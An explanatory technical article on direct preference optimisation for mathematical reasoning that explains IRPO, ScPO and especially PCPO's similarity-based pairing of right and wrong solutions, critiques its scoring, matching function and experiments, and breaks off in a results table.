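# Choosing preference pairs by token-level similarity in direct preference optimisation for reasoning

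## What does direct preference optimisation learn from a pair of answers?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback and tested it on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. Other researchers soon applied it to mathematics and logic, where a program can check the final answer, so people don't have to judge which response is better.

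That change of subject meant someone had to choose which right and wrong solutions to pair. In the original pipeline, each prompt came with two responses, which made the pair. But on a mathematics problem, a model can write ten right solutions and six wrong ones. Whether the choice matters depends on what DPO learns from a pair.

### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

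Products like this shrink fast. A 200-token solution that averages 0.9 per token has a probability below one in a billion, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean higher probability. A response with a log-probability of −38 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with −40, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

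A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). In mathematics, the chosen response is usually one with a correct final answer.

### The loss and its gradient

Before DPO, learning from preferences took two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x, y)$, to a set of human comparisons. They usually assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer the first response to the second with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

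Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that this second stage has an exact solution. The best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

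The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward. To get $\hat r(x,y)$, take the response's log-probability under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, subtract its log-probability under the reference model, and multiply the result by $\beta$. The implicit reward is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when less likely.

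The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor weights each pair. It is near 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward, one half when the two tie, and close to 0 when the chosen response is well ahead, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. The constant $\beta$ scales the step and also appears inside $\sigma$. When $\beta$ is large, a small change in probability is enough to make the loss small, which keeps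 the model near the reference.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table shows the pair at the first training step and at two possible later points.

| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Difference | Loss | $\sigma$ factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
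| Chosen response rises | −39 | −41 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Both responses fall | −42 | −44 | −1.0 and −3.0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

At the start, the rejected response is 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one, yet the loss is the same as if they were equally likely, because DPO measures only change from the reference model. The last two rows are more troubling because they have the same loss, even though the correct solution has become more likely in the second row and 7.4 times less likely in the third. The losses match because the wrong solution's probability has fallen by an even larger factor in the third row. Researchers call such a fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, and it depends on how similar the two responses are.

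The loss also uses totals over whole responses and doesn't mark the token where a solution went wrong. *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution to a school word problem that adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it. The steps before the mistake are right, and the steps after it may follow correctly from the wrong number, but DPO still lowers the probability of the whole response. The model can learn which part was wrong only from the contrast with the other response in the pair, so the choice of that response might matter.

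### Sampling and labelling

For reasoning tasks, researchers build the pairs from the model's own responses. For each training problem, they sample $N$ responses, with enough randomness that they differ, and compare each final answer with the known solution. This gives $p$ right responses and $q$ wrong ones, with $p + q = N$. Any right response can be paired with any wrong one, so there are $p \times q$ possible pairs.

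In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) sample 16 responses per problem and pair right responses with wrong ones. Ten right and six wrong responses give 60 pairs, an even split gives the maximum of 64, and fifteen right and one wrong give 15. A problem the model always or never solves gives none. The usable data therefore comes from problems that are moderately difficult for the model, and the set changes as the model improves.

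How far to trust the labels depends on the kind of answer. Hwang and colleagues argue that when the answer is a number, a correct one strongly suggests sound steps, since there are so many ways to be wrong. In a multiple-choice test, a model can reason badly and still choose the right letter. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (Jiao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain DPO on right-versus-wrong pairs still raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 45.5% to 53.1% on LogiQA-v2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Adding pairs of correct solutions, ranked by the estimated quality of their steps, raised it to 55.5%. The right-versus-wrong pairs therefore produced 7.6 of the 10 points gained, even though the multiple-choice format ought to make their labels less reliable.

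### IRPO: pairing by correctness

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced a method, usually called IRPO, that later work on mathematics uses as a baseline. Their main experiment used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and sorted them into right and wrong, adding the human-written solution to the right ones so that this list was never empty. They then paired the first right solution with the first wrong one, the second with the second, and so on, returning to the top of a list when it ran out, until they had ten pairs per problem. After training, they sampled new solutions from the new model and repeated the whole procedure, with the latest model as the next reference.

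Their loss adds a second term to DPO, the negative log-likelihood or NLL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and $\alpha$ is a weight, set to 1. The NLL term falls only when the chosen response becomes likelier. If the chosen response in the worked example is 100 tokens long, the term is 0.39 in the row where it rises and 0.42 in the row where both fall, so the two states no longer cost the same. Nor does its upward push on the chosen response's log-probability fade as the lead over the rejected one grows, as DPO's does.

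After one round, the model went from 55.6% to 73.1% on the GSM8K test. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 65.2%. Further rounds gave 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, so the gains had nearly stopped by the fourth. Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities during training. The chosen responses became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the NLL term. In both cases, the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening. The problem with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone was that it made the rejected ones more likely too.

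*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now teaches this as a standard remedy, available as a setting in the TRL training library. It argues that DPO can teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad without teaching it to produce good reasoning, partly because the chosen response may be unlike anything the model would write. That reason doesn't fit well here, because the model wrote nearly all of the chosen responses itself. The eleven-point benefit from the NLL term also may not carry over to other setups. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on IRPO's pairs for one round, plain DPO scored 79.8% on GSM8K and DPO with the NLL term scored 79.1%. They used a different model, a larger $\beta$ (0.5 against 0.1) and a lower learning rate, any of which could account for the different result.

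### ScPO: pairing by vote

IRPO requires the correct answers. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use a vote instead. They sample $k$ responses to a problem and count how many arrive at each final answer. They take the chosen response from the group with the most votes and the rejected one from the group with the fewest. They discard problems where no answer gets enough votes, which removed half the problems in the first round on mathematics. The method assumes that a model's mistakes tend to scatter, so several solutions rarely agree on the same wrong answer. When they do agree on one, ScPO trains the model towards the mistake.

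To limit the damage each pair counts in proportion to how lopsided the vote was:

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

Here $V$ is the number of votes for a response's final answer, $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. If eight samples split five, two and one between three answers, the chosen response is one of the five, the rejected response is the one with a single vote, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A split of seven to one gives a weight of 0.75. The weight multiplies both the DPO term and an NLL term like IRPO's. Where the correct answer is known, Prasad and colleagues pair responses by correctness and set the weight to 1. If it is known for every problem, the loss is the same as IRPO's.

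The vote is a surprisingly good substitute for known answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 41.2% on GSM8K. Two rounds of ScPO without any correct answers raised this to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for IRPO with them. This comparison slightly overstates how well the vote works, because ScPO also trained on several thousand extra problems that a model had written. IRPO with pairs picked by an outside reward model's scores reached only 50.1%. Combining known answers with the vote on extra problems gave the best result, 66.6%.

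Neither recipe uses the wording of the responses to pair them. IRPO pairs them by their place in a list, and ScPO draws one at random from each group, so chance determines which of the 60 possible pairs in the earlier example reach training. Yang and colleagues object to this and use IRPO and ScPO as baselines for their own method, PCPO. It uses most-similar pairing, which matches each rejected response with the chosen response closest to it.

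### Pass@1 and Maj@8

Yang and colleagues report two scores for each model. Pass@1, or greedy accuracy, is the share of test problems the model gets right in a single response when it picks the most probable token at every step. For Maj@8, the model writes eight responses with some randomness, and the most common answer is counted as its answer. Before any of this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.3% on GSM8K by Pass@1 and 81.6% by Maj@8.

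Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. On AMC23, a set of 40 harder competition problems, the same model scored 10.0% with one response and 7.5% with the vote, a difference of one problem. The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In ScPO's second round on GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.9% while the accuracy of the eight-way vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had become better at giving its own majority answer on the first try without solving many new problems.

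### DPO and reinforcement learning in 2026

For reasoning, most of the field has moved to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which *PaperGym* (2026) calls the dominant approach after a model's initial training. In the common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to a problem, a program marks each one, and training favours those that did better than the rest of the group. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the Mellum 2 developers' data has an unambiguous check that a program can run, so they don't need a reward model, whose errors might swamp the training signal.

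GRPO is closer to DPO than their names suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with verifiable rewards amounts to a contrastive loss with adaptive weights, which contrasts right and wrong responses with a strength that depends on how often the model succeeds. *Olmo 3* (2025) discards groups whose responses all earned the same reward because they produce no gradient, just as a problem with no wrong responses produces no pairs for DPO. Unlike DPO, GRPO doesn't match responses into pairs, but compares each one with its whole group. Jiao and colleagues compared the two methods directly on LogiQA-v2, using the same kind of step-by-step rewards, and both finished at 57.3%. They tested only one 7-billion-parameter model in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's largest models.

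DPO is now used mostly as one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the newer tool for domains like mathematics. *Ministral 3* (2026) fits this description, since its developers apply an online form of DPO after reinforcement learning to improve conversation. Olmo 3's reasoning model instead went through DPO first, on about 200,000 pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The *Jais 2* (2026) team also used more than 200,000 pairs, including some on mathematics, for its Arabic-centred models.

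A few teams still rely on DPO alone after supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, report a family of Japanese reasoning models trained without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled four responses, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. For most pairs, they required a gap of at least two points on a ten-point scale. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 154,561 such pairs, about a tenth of them from purely mathematical sources. They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. Apart from this length limit, they did not consider how similar the two texts were.

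## How is each wrong answer matched with the most similar right one?

Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained on IRPO's or ScPO's pairs may have trouble picking up small but decisive differences between right and wrong solutions. When two solutions set out a problem in different ways, most of the contrast between them is stylistic. The mistake accounts for most of the contrast when the solutions match almost word for word until one adds where it should have multiplied.

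Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization (PCPO) looks for such close pairs in two stages. It first uses edit distance to shortlist right responses for each wrong one, then picks from the shortlist by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that the right and wrong responses share. Like IRPO, it needs known answers to tell right responses from wrong ones.

### The shortlist

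For each training problem, the current model writes 16 responses. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, leaving out the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5% of probability. A program then sorts the responses into right and wrong by their final answers. For each wrong response, PCPO measures how far away each right response is and keeps the nearest eight, or all of them if there are eight or fewer.

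The measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A program can find it by filling in a table. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of sequence $b$. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min\big\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\big\}$$

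The three options are to delete a token, insert one, or align the two latest tokens, which requires a substitution only if they differ. The table starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, since reducing $i$ tokens to an empty sequence takes $i$ deletions and building $j$ tokens from an empty sequence takes $j$ insertions.

Suppose a problem asks for the price of four apples at 3 dollars each, and count every word or number as one token. The model has written one wrong solution and two right ones:

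- Rejected: "4 apples cost 3 each so total is 7"
- Chosen A: "4 apples cost 3 each so total is 12"
- Chosen B: "multiply 3 by 4 to get 12"

Chosen A is one substitution away from the rejected solution. The shortest edit sequence to chosen B keeps the "3". One substitution and two deletions turn the three tokens before it into "multiply", and five more substitutions turn "each so total is 7" into "by 4 to get 12". The distance is therefore 8, almost as much as the 9 edits needed to replace the whole solution.

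With only 16 responses, the edit-distance shortlist removes very few pairs, so most of the selection happens in the next stage. The shortlist keeps 48 of the 60 possible pairs when ten responses are right and six are wrong, and all 64 when they split evenly.

### Agreement between token probabilities

The model then computes the probability of every token in each response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each response needs only one pass, no matter how many pairs it belongs to.

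A matching function then lines up the tokens that the two responses have in common, in order. The same word can have quite different probabilities in the two places, because different text comes before it. For each matched token, PCPO measures how well the two probabilities agree:

$$c_t = \exp\big(-\,|\log P_w - \log P_l|\,\big) = \frac{\min(P_w,\,P_l)}{\max(P_w,\,P_l)}$$

Here $P_w$ is the token's probability in the chosen response and $P_l$ its probability in the rejected one. The two forms are equal because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the agreement is the smaller probability divided by the larger. It is 1 when the probabilities are equal and approaches 0 as one becomes much smaller than the other. Because it depends only on their ratio, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give an agreement of 0.5, and so do 0.02 and 0.01.

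In the apple example, the rejected solution and chosen A share eight tokens, "4 apples cost 3 each so total is". Each follows the same text in both solutions, so its two probabilities are identical and its agreement is 1. Chosen B also has a "3" and a "4", but in the opposite order, so only one can match. The matching function takes the "3". If the model gives the "3" a probability of 0.6 after "multiply" and 0.3 after "4 apples cost", its agreement is 0.5.

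### The score and the final pick

To get the pair-weighted score, PCPO adds up the agreements and divides by the number of tokens in the rejected response:

$$s_w(y_w \mid y_l) = \frac{\sum_t c_t}{|y_l|}$$

A token without a match adds zero to the sum. The score lies between 0 and 1. Chosen A scores 8/9, or 0.89, and chosen B scores 0.5/9, or 0.06. PCPO keeps only the highest-scoring chosen response from the shortlist, here chosen A.

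Each wrong response ends up in exactly one pair, so six wrong and ten right responses give six pairs instead of the possible 60. Several wrong responses can share the same right one, and a right response that takes an unusual approach may never be the nearest match and so never enter training. A problem with one right response and fifteen wrong ones yields fifteen pairs, all with the same chosen response. The hardest problems therefore supply the most pairs, and they also give PCPO the fewest right responses to choose from.

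### The loss

The score also decides how much each pair counts in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PCPO}} = -\,s_w \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{s_w}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This is IRPO's loss multiplied by $s_w$. The score scales the DPO and NLL terms equally, so their balance within a pair doesn't change. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5. The token probabilities for the score come from the model at the start of the round, which is also the reference model. As in IRPO, the procedure then repeats with the new model.

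If both apple pairs went into training, the pair with chosen A would count 16 times as much as the pair with chosen B. Real differences are smaller, because PCPO has already discarded the low-scoring partners. Weights still vary between wrong responses, and those with a close counterpart among the right solutions get larger ones. The relative sizes are mainly what matter. Halving every score would change little, because the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient.

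PCPO weights each pair's loss by how similar the two responses are, while ScPO weights it by how lopsided the vote on the problem was, which reflects confidence in the label. Neither method weights individual tokens. PCPO compares responses token by token to choose and weight a pair, but DPO then raises or lowers the probability of each response as a whole.

### Four solutions to a problem about DVDs

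Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem. Maria buys 8 DVDs at $15 each from Store A, 12 at $12 each from Store B and 5 online at $16.99 each, with 15% off at the two stores. She pays $309.35. They show four responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two right and two wrong. One right and one wrong solution begin with Maria ("Maria bought 8 DVDs"), and the other two begin with the shop ("At Store A"). The four possible pairs scored as follows:

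| | Wrong solution beginning with Maria | Wrong solution beginning with the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution beginning with Maria | 0.791 | 0.559 |
| Right solution beginning with the shop | 0.525 | 0.793 |

PCPO pairs each wrong solution with the right solution most similar to it. A method that uses only final answers can't distinguish between the two right solutions, so it would produce these pairs only by chance.

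The pairs also look useful. Both wrong solutions contain the same mistake, taking 15% of $120 + $144 to be $45 when it is $39.60. Both right solutions first write the sum out as $264. A model trained on this contrast might learn the good habit of adding before taking the percentage. But the solutions in a pair also differ in incidental ways. Where one has "is" the other has "was", and the right solution that begins with the shop has 0.15 where its wrong partner has 15/100. DPO can't distinguish these differences from the error, so it trains on them as well.

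Edit distance would also have matched the wrong solution beginning with Maria to the right solution that begins the same way, but only narrowly. Counted in whole words, the wrong solution is about 52 edits from that right solution and about 59 from the other. The similarity scores, 0.791 and 0.525, separate the two candidates much more clearly. This is partly because the right solution beginning with Maria is wordy ("the total cost of her purchase at Store A is"), and each surplus word adds an edit but doesn't lower the score. About three-quarters of the wrong solution's words have a counterpart in that solution, against about two-thirds in the other. The remaining difference presumably comes from the probabilities, from splitting words and numbers into tokens, or from the matching function. The probabilities may therefore have widened the margin in this example, though they weren't needed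 to find the match.

### How much do the probabilities add to edit distance?

Yang and colleagues also checked how the final picks ranked by edit distance. PCPO picked the nearest right response in 50.2% of cases and the second nearest in another 20%. The nearest five accounted for 95.4% of picks. They conclude from this that a shortlist of five would do almost as well as one of eight.

Some of the agreement between the probability stage and edit distance is forced, because many wrong responses have only a few right ones to be matched with. These numbers are therefore not quite enough to conclude that the probability stage mostly repeats the choice edit distance would have made. If a problem has only one right response, that response is the nearest, and PCPO must pick it. If it has five or fewer, the pick must be among the nearest five. Such problems make up a large share of the count, because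 a problem with few right responses has many wrong ones.

To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose that every number of right responses from 1 to 15 were equally common and that PCPO picked from each shortlist at random.

| Final pick | PCPO, as reported | Random picks, under this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by edit distance | 50.2% | 32% |
| Among the nearest five | 95.4% | 85% |

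The real distribution of right responses is surely different, so the right-hand column is only a guide, but 95.4% is much less impressive when compared with 85%. Under the same assumption, one in eight wrong responses would have only one candidate. Excluding those, PCPO would have picked the nearest right response about 43% of the time, so the two measures, though clearly related, probably disagreed more often than not when there was a choice.

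However, PCPO's disagreement with the edit-distance ranking doesn't show that the probabilities improve the choice. The nearest two or three responses may be so alike that it makes no difference which one PCPO takes. The wordy DVD solution also suggests that PCPO can depart from the ranking for reasons unrelated to the probabilities, because surplus words in the chosen response count as edits but don't lower the score. A program that only counted matched tokens, without a language model, would depart from the ranking in the same way.

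The probabilities discount tokens that match in wording but follow different text. For many tokens, the discount must be small. Once a model has written "8 * $15 =", the next few tokens are nearly certain, and any token with a probability of at least 0.9 in both responses has an agreement of at least 0.9. The discount matters more when two responses diverge early. For example, a wrong solution of 100 tokens might have two right candidates, each of which replaces five of its tokens. Both are at edit distance 5, but PCPO prefers the one that diverges late. If the replacements come at the very end, the 95 shared tokens all agree perfectly and the score is 0.95. If they come at the very beginning, all 95 shared tokens follow altered text, and with an average agreement of 0.9 the score is 0.86.

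Yang and colleagues compared PCPO's pairs with those of methods that ignore similarity. Any gain over those methods could come from either stage of PCPO's matching, so it can't show that the token probabilities are worth computing. The direct test would be to train one model on pairs picked by edit distance alone and another on PCPO's pairs, with the same loss.

### Dividing by one length

Yang and colleagues write that they divide by the combined length of the two responses, but their formula divides by the length of the rejected response. The DVD scores show that they used the formula. The number of matched tokens can't exceed the length of the shorter response, which is at most half the combined length, so dividing by the combined length could never give a score above 0.5. Two of the four DVD scores are close to 0.8.

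The PCPO paper presents the division as a way to make scores fair across responses of different lengths. But it doesn't affect which partner is chosen, because PCPO compares candidates for one rejected response at a time and divides all their scores by the same number. PCPO therefore picks the right response with the largest total agreement. A longer right response has more tokens that might match, and those that don't match do not lower its total.

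An extreme example is a third right solution to the apple problem, chosen C, which makes the same mistake as the rejected solution and then corrects it: "4 apples cost 3 each so total is 7 no wait it is 12".

| Right solution | Tokens | Edit distance | Total agreement | PCPO's score | Divided by both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Chosen B | 7 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
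| Chosen C | 14 | 5 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Chosen C contains the whole wrong solution, so it gets a perfect score, and PCPO picks it over chosen A. Edit distance ranks chosen A much higher, and so does the version that divides by both lengths. A DPO step on the pair with chosen C favours carrying on after the mistake over stopping there. That may still be useful, since recovering from a mistake is a useful skill, but it doesn't teach the model to favour 12 over 7 in the sentence where the mistake occurs, as PCPO is supposed to.

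The division does affect the weights, because the score can't exceed the length of the chosen response divided by that of the rejected one. A wrong response of 400 tokens paired with a right one of 200 can score at most 0.5, while a wrong response of 100 tokens paired with the same right one can score 1. Long wrong responses therefore tend to get less weight than short ones. The selection also favours long right responses, so both steps favour pairs in which the right response is the longer one. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to write longer responses. The LLM-jp-4 developers limited the ratio of the two lengths to avoid lopsided pairs. PCPO has no such limit, although its edit-distance shortlist will exclude some of the worst cases when there are more than eight right responses.

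### Shared openings

A pair with a long shared prefix gets a high score almost regardless of the rest. If a wrong solution of 200 tokens shares its first 150 tokens with a right one, and the matching function lines them up, each of the 150 has an agreement of exactly 1, so the score is at least 0.75. A right solution that then corrects one number and continues in the same way might score 0.95, and one that continues differently might score 0.80. Both would probably score higher than any right solution that was phrased differently from the start.

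The model also learns nothing from these tokens through the DPO term, because they add the same amount to the log-probability of both responses and cancel when the loss subtracts one from the other. Between the rejected apple solution and chosen A, only the probabilities of "12" and "7" after "so total is" are left to compare. This is the method's aim, since a longer shared opening leaves fewer differences besides the mistake. But most of the score can then come from tokens that cancel, so the tokens the model does learn from through DPO have little influence on the weight. The shared opening affects training only through the NLL term, which raises the probability of the entire chosen response.

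### Wording and validity

High agreement on a token means that two contexts made it about equally likely. Two irrelevant contexts can do this too. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 in both responses has an agreement of 1. The formula therefore doesn't support Yang and colleagues' reasoning that high agreement suggests the text before a token was the most relevant context for predicting it. They present the score as a measure of the internal logical connections in the responses, but it only compares one response with the other and doesn't measure whether either is coherent.

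The paper's illustration of the matching function shows its limits. A box holds 55 oranges, Deborah has 11 more in a bag, and Susan puts 35 into the box. The right solution leaves the bag out and gets 90, and the wrong one includes it and gets 101. Where the right solution has "we don't add those to the box yet" about Deborah's oranges, the wrong one has "we need to add those to the box". The phrases give opposite instructions, but the words "add those to the box" can match in both. After "add those", "to the box" is easy to predict in either solution, so the agreement on those words is likely to be high. The disagreement that decides the answer is confined to two or three tokens, which don't count towards the matching total.

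Matching by similarity is harmless, and even desirable, when the right answer's reasoning is sound, but it can favour right answers that rest on bad reasoning. If a response follows the same faulty method as a wrong one and reaches the correct number through a second mistake or a lucky guess, the two will share much of their wording. That response is therefore a strong candidate for the closest match, and PCPO would give the pair a large weight. Random pairing would pick such a response only as often as it occurs. Lucky answers are more likely in multiple-choice tests, so PCPO looks better suited to the mathematics problems it was made for than to logic questions with four options.

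### The matching function

Yang and colleagues describe the matching function as finding the longest common subsequence of the two responses, which is the longest list of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Their pseudocode, however, uses a different method, SequenceMatcher from Python's standard *difflib* module. According to the *difflib* documentation, SequenceMatcher first finds the longest unbroken run of items that the two sequences share, then repeats the search separately to the left and right of that run.

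An early choice can therefore rule out better matches. Suppose two solutions share a 20-token sentence, which comes first in the chosen response and last in the rejected one. They also share three 15-token sentences, in the same order but with different words between them. The longest common subsequence consists of the three shorter sentences, which total 45 tokens. SequenceMatcher picks the 20-token sentence because it is the longest single run. Nothing comes before it in the chosen response and nothing after it in the rejected one, so the search stops with 20 matches instead of 45. Solutions that go through the same steps in a different order will sometimes look less alike than they are.

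SequenceMatcher's result can also depend on the order of its two inputs. An older edition of the Python documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", whose longest common subsequence has two letters. With "diet" first, SequenceMatcher finds two matching letters. With "tide" first, it finds only the "t", because that letter starts one word and ends the other, which leaves nothing to match on either side. PCPO always puts the chosen response first, so its results are at least consistent.

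Frequent tokens cause a different problem. When the second sequence has at least 200 items, SequenceMatcher by default treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of it as junk. A junk item can extend an adjacent match between rarer items, but it can't start a match. The rule exists to speed up comparisons of computer programs, in which the same trivial lines recur hundreds of times. In PCPO the second sequence is the rejected response, so if that response is 200 tokens long, any token that appears at least four times in it is treated as junk. In mathematics, these tokens will often include the equals sign, the dollar sign and some numbers.

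A bug report by hagna (2008), *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, led Python's developers to document the rule and add a switch to turn it off. In the discussion, one developer gave an extreme example. An "x" followed by 199 copies of "y" had a similarity of 0.9975 out of 1 to a string of 199 "y"s, but adding a 200th "y" to the second string reduced the similarity to 0. Written solutions should lose much less similarity, because their vocabulary is far more varied and most of their common tokens sit next to rarer ones that match. But the missed matches will tend to be in the arithmetic around a mistake. For example, one right DVD solution ends with $348.95 − $39.60 = $309.35, and its wrong partner with $348.95 − $45 = $303.95. The equals sign and the dollar sign after it stand between numbers that differ, so they would match in a shorter response but probably not in one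 of 200 tokens or more.

This probably does more harm to the weights than to the choice of partner. SequenceMatcher's list of junk tokens depends only on the rejected response, so the same list applies to every candidate for that response. But the weights are compared across problems, and a wrong solution of 205 tokens could get a lower weight than an almost identical one of 195. The pseudocode leaves the autojunk option at its default, and setting it to False would remove the jump at 200 tokens. A table much like the one for edit distance would find a true longest common subsequence.

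## Does most-similar pairing raise accuracy in mathematics?

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, PCPO usually scored higher than IRPO and ScPO. Its lead was mostly one to three points on the larger tests for two of the models, and close to zero for the other two, which started out stronger. But the researchers report only one training run per model and method, and they left out the comparisons that would show whether similarity produced the gain.

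### Four models and four tests

The four starting models, or seed models, have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are general chat models, while Mathstral-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct specialise in mathematics. The 30,000 training problems came in equal parts from the GSM8K training set, the MATH training set of competition problems, and two larger collections, Orca-Math (word problems) and CN-K12 (school exercises). Training ran for two rounds of 15,000 examples each, with the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every method.

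Stopping after two rounds may have limited IRPO's accuracy more than ScPO's. Prasad and colleagues found that a third round of ScPO brought minimal gains, whereas a third round of IRPO added three points on GSM8K in Pang and colleagues' original experiments.

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and AMC23 has only 40 problems. The percentages reported for OlympiadBench are consistent with a set of 675 olympiad problems. Each cell below gives greedy accuracy (Pass@1) followed by majority-vote accuracy over eight answers (Maj@8), in per cent, after the second round.

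| Seed model | Test | Untrained | IRPO | ScPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 71.3 / 81.6 | 81.1 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 88.6 | 82.8 / 88.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 30.8 / 34.2 | 30.6 / 36.6 | 32.2 / 36.4 | 33.2 / 38.4 |
| | OlympiadBench | 8.1 / 10.2 | 6.7 / 9.8 | 7.9 / 10.5 | 9.5 / 11.7 |
| | AMC23 | 10.0 / 7.5 | 0 / 12.5 | 5.0 / 17.5 | 10.0 / 20.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | GSM8K | 84.3 / 91.4 | 87.7 / 91.4 | 87.6 / 92.3 | 89.0 / 92.3 |
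| | MATH-500 | 57.2 / 63.2 | 58.4 / 66.8 | 60.4 / 66.8 | 61.8 / 69.4 |
| | OlympiadBench | 21.8 / 26.7 | 24.6 / 29.2 | 24.1 / 30.7 | 25.2 / 32.1 |
| | AMC23 | 25.0 / 40.0 | 20.0 / 30.0 | 27.5 / 40.0 | 32.5 / 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 92.3 / 94.0 | 92.3 / 93.9 | 92.3 / 93.9 | 92.6 / 94.1 |
| | MATH-500 | 76.4 / 81.2 | 77.6 / 81.2 | 76.8 / 81.4 | 78.0 / 82.4 |
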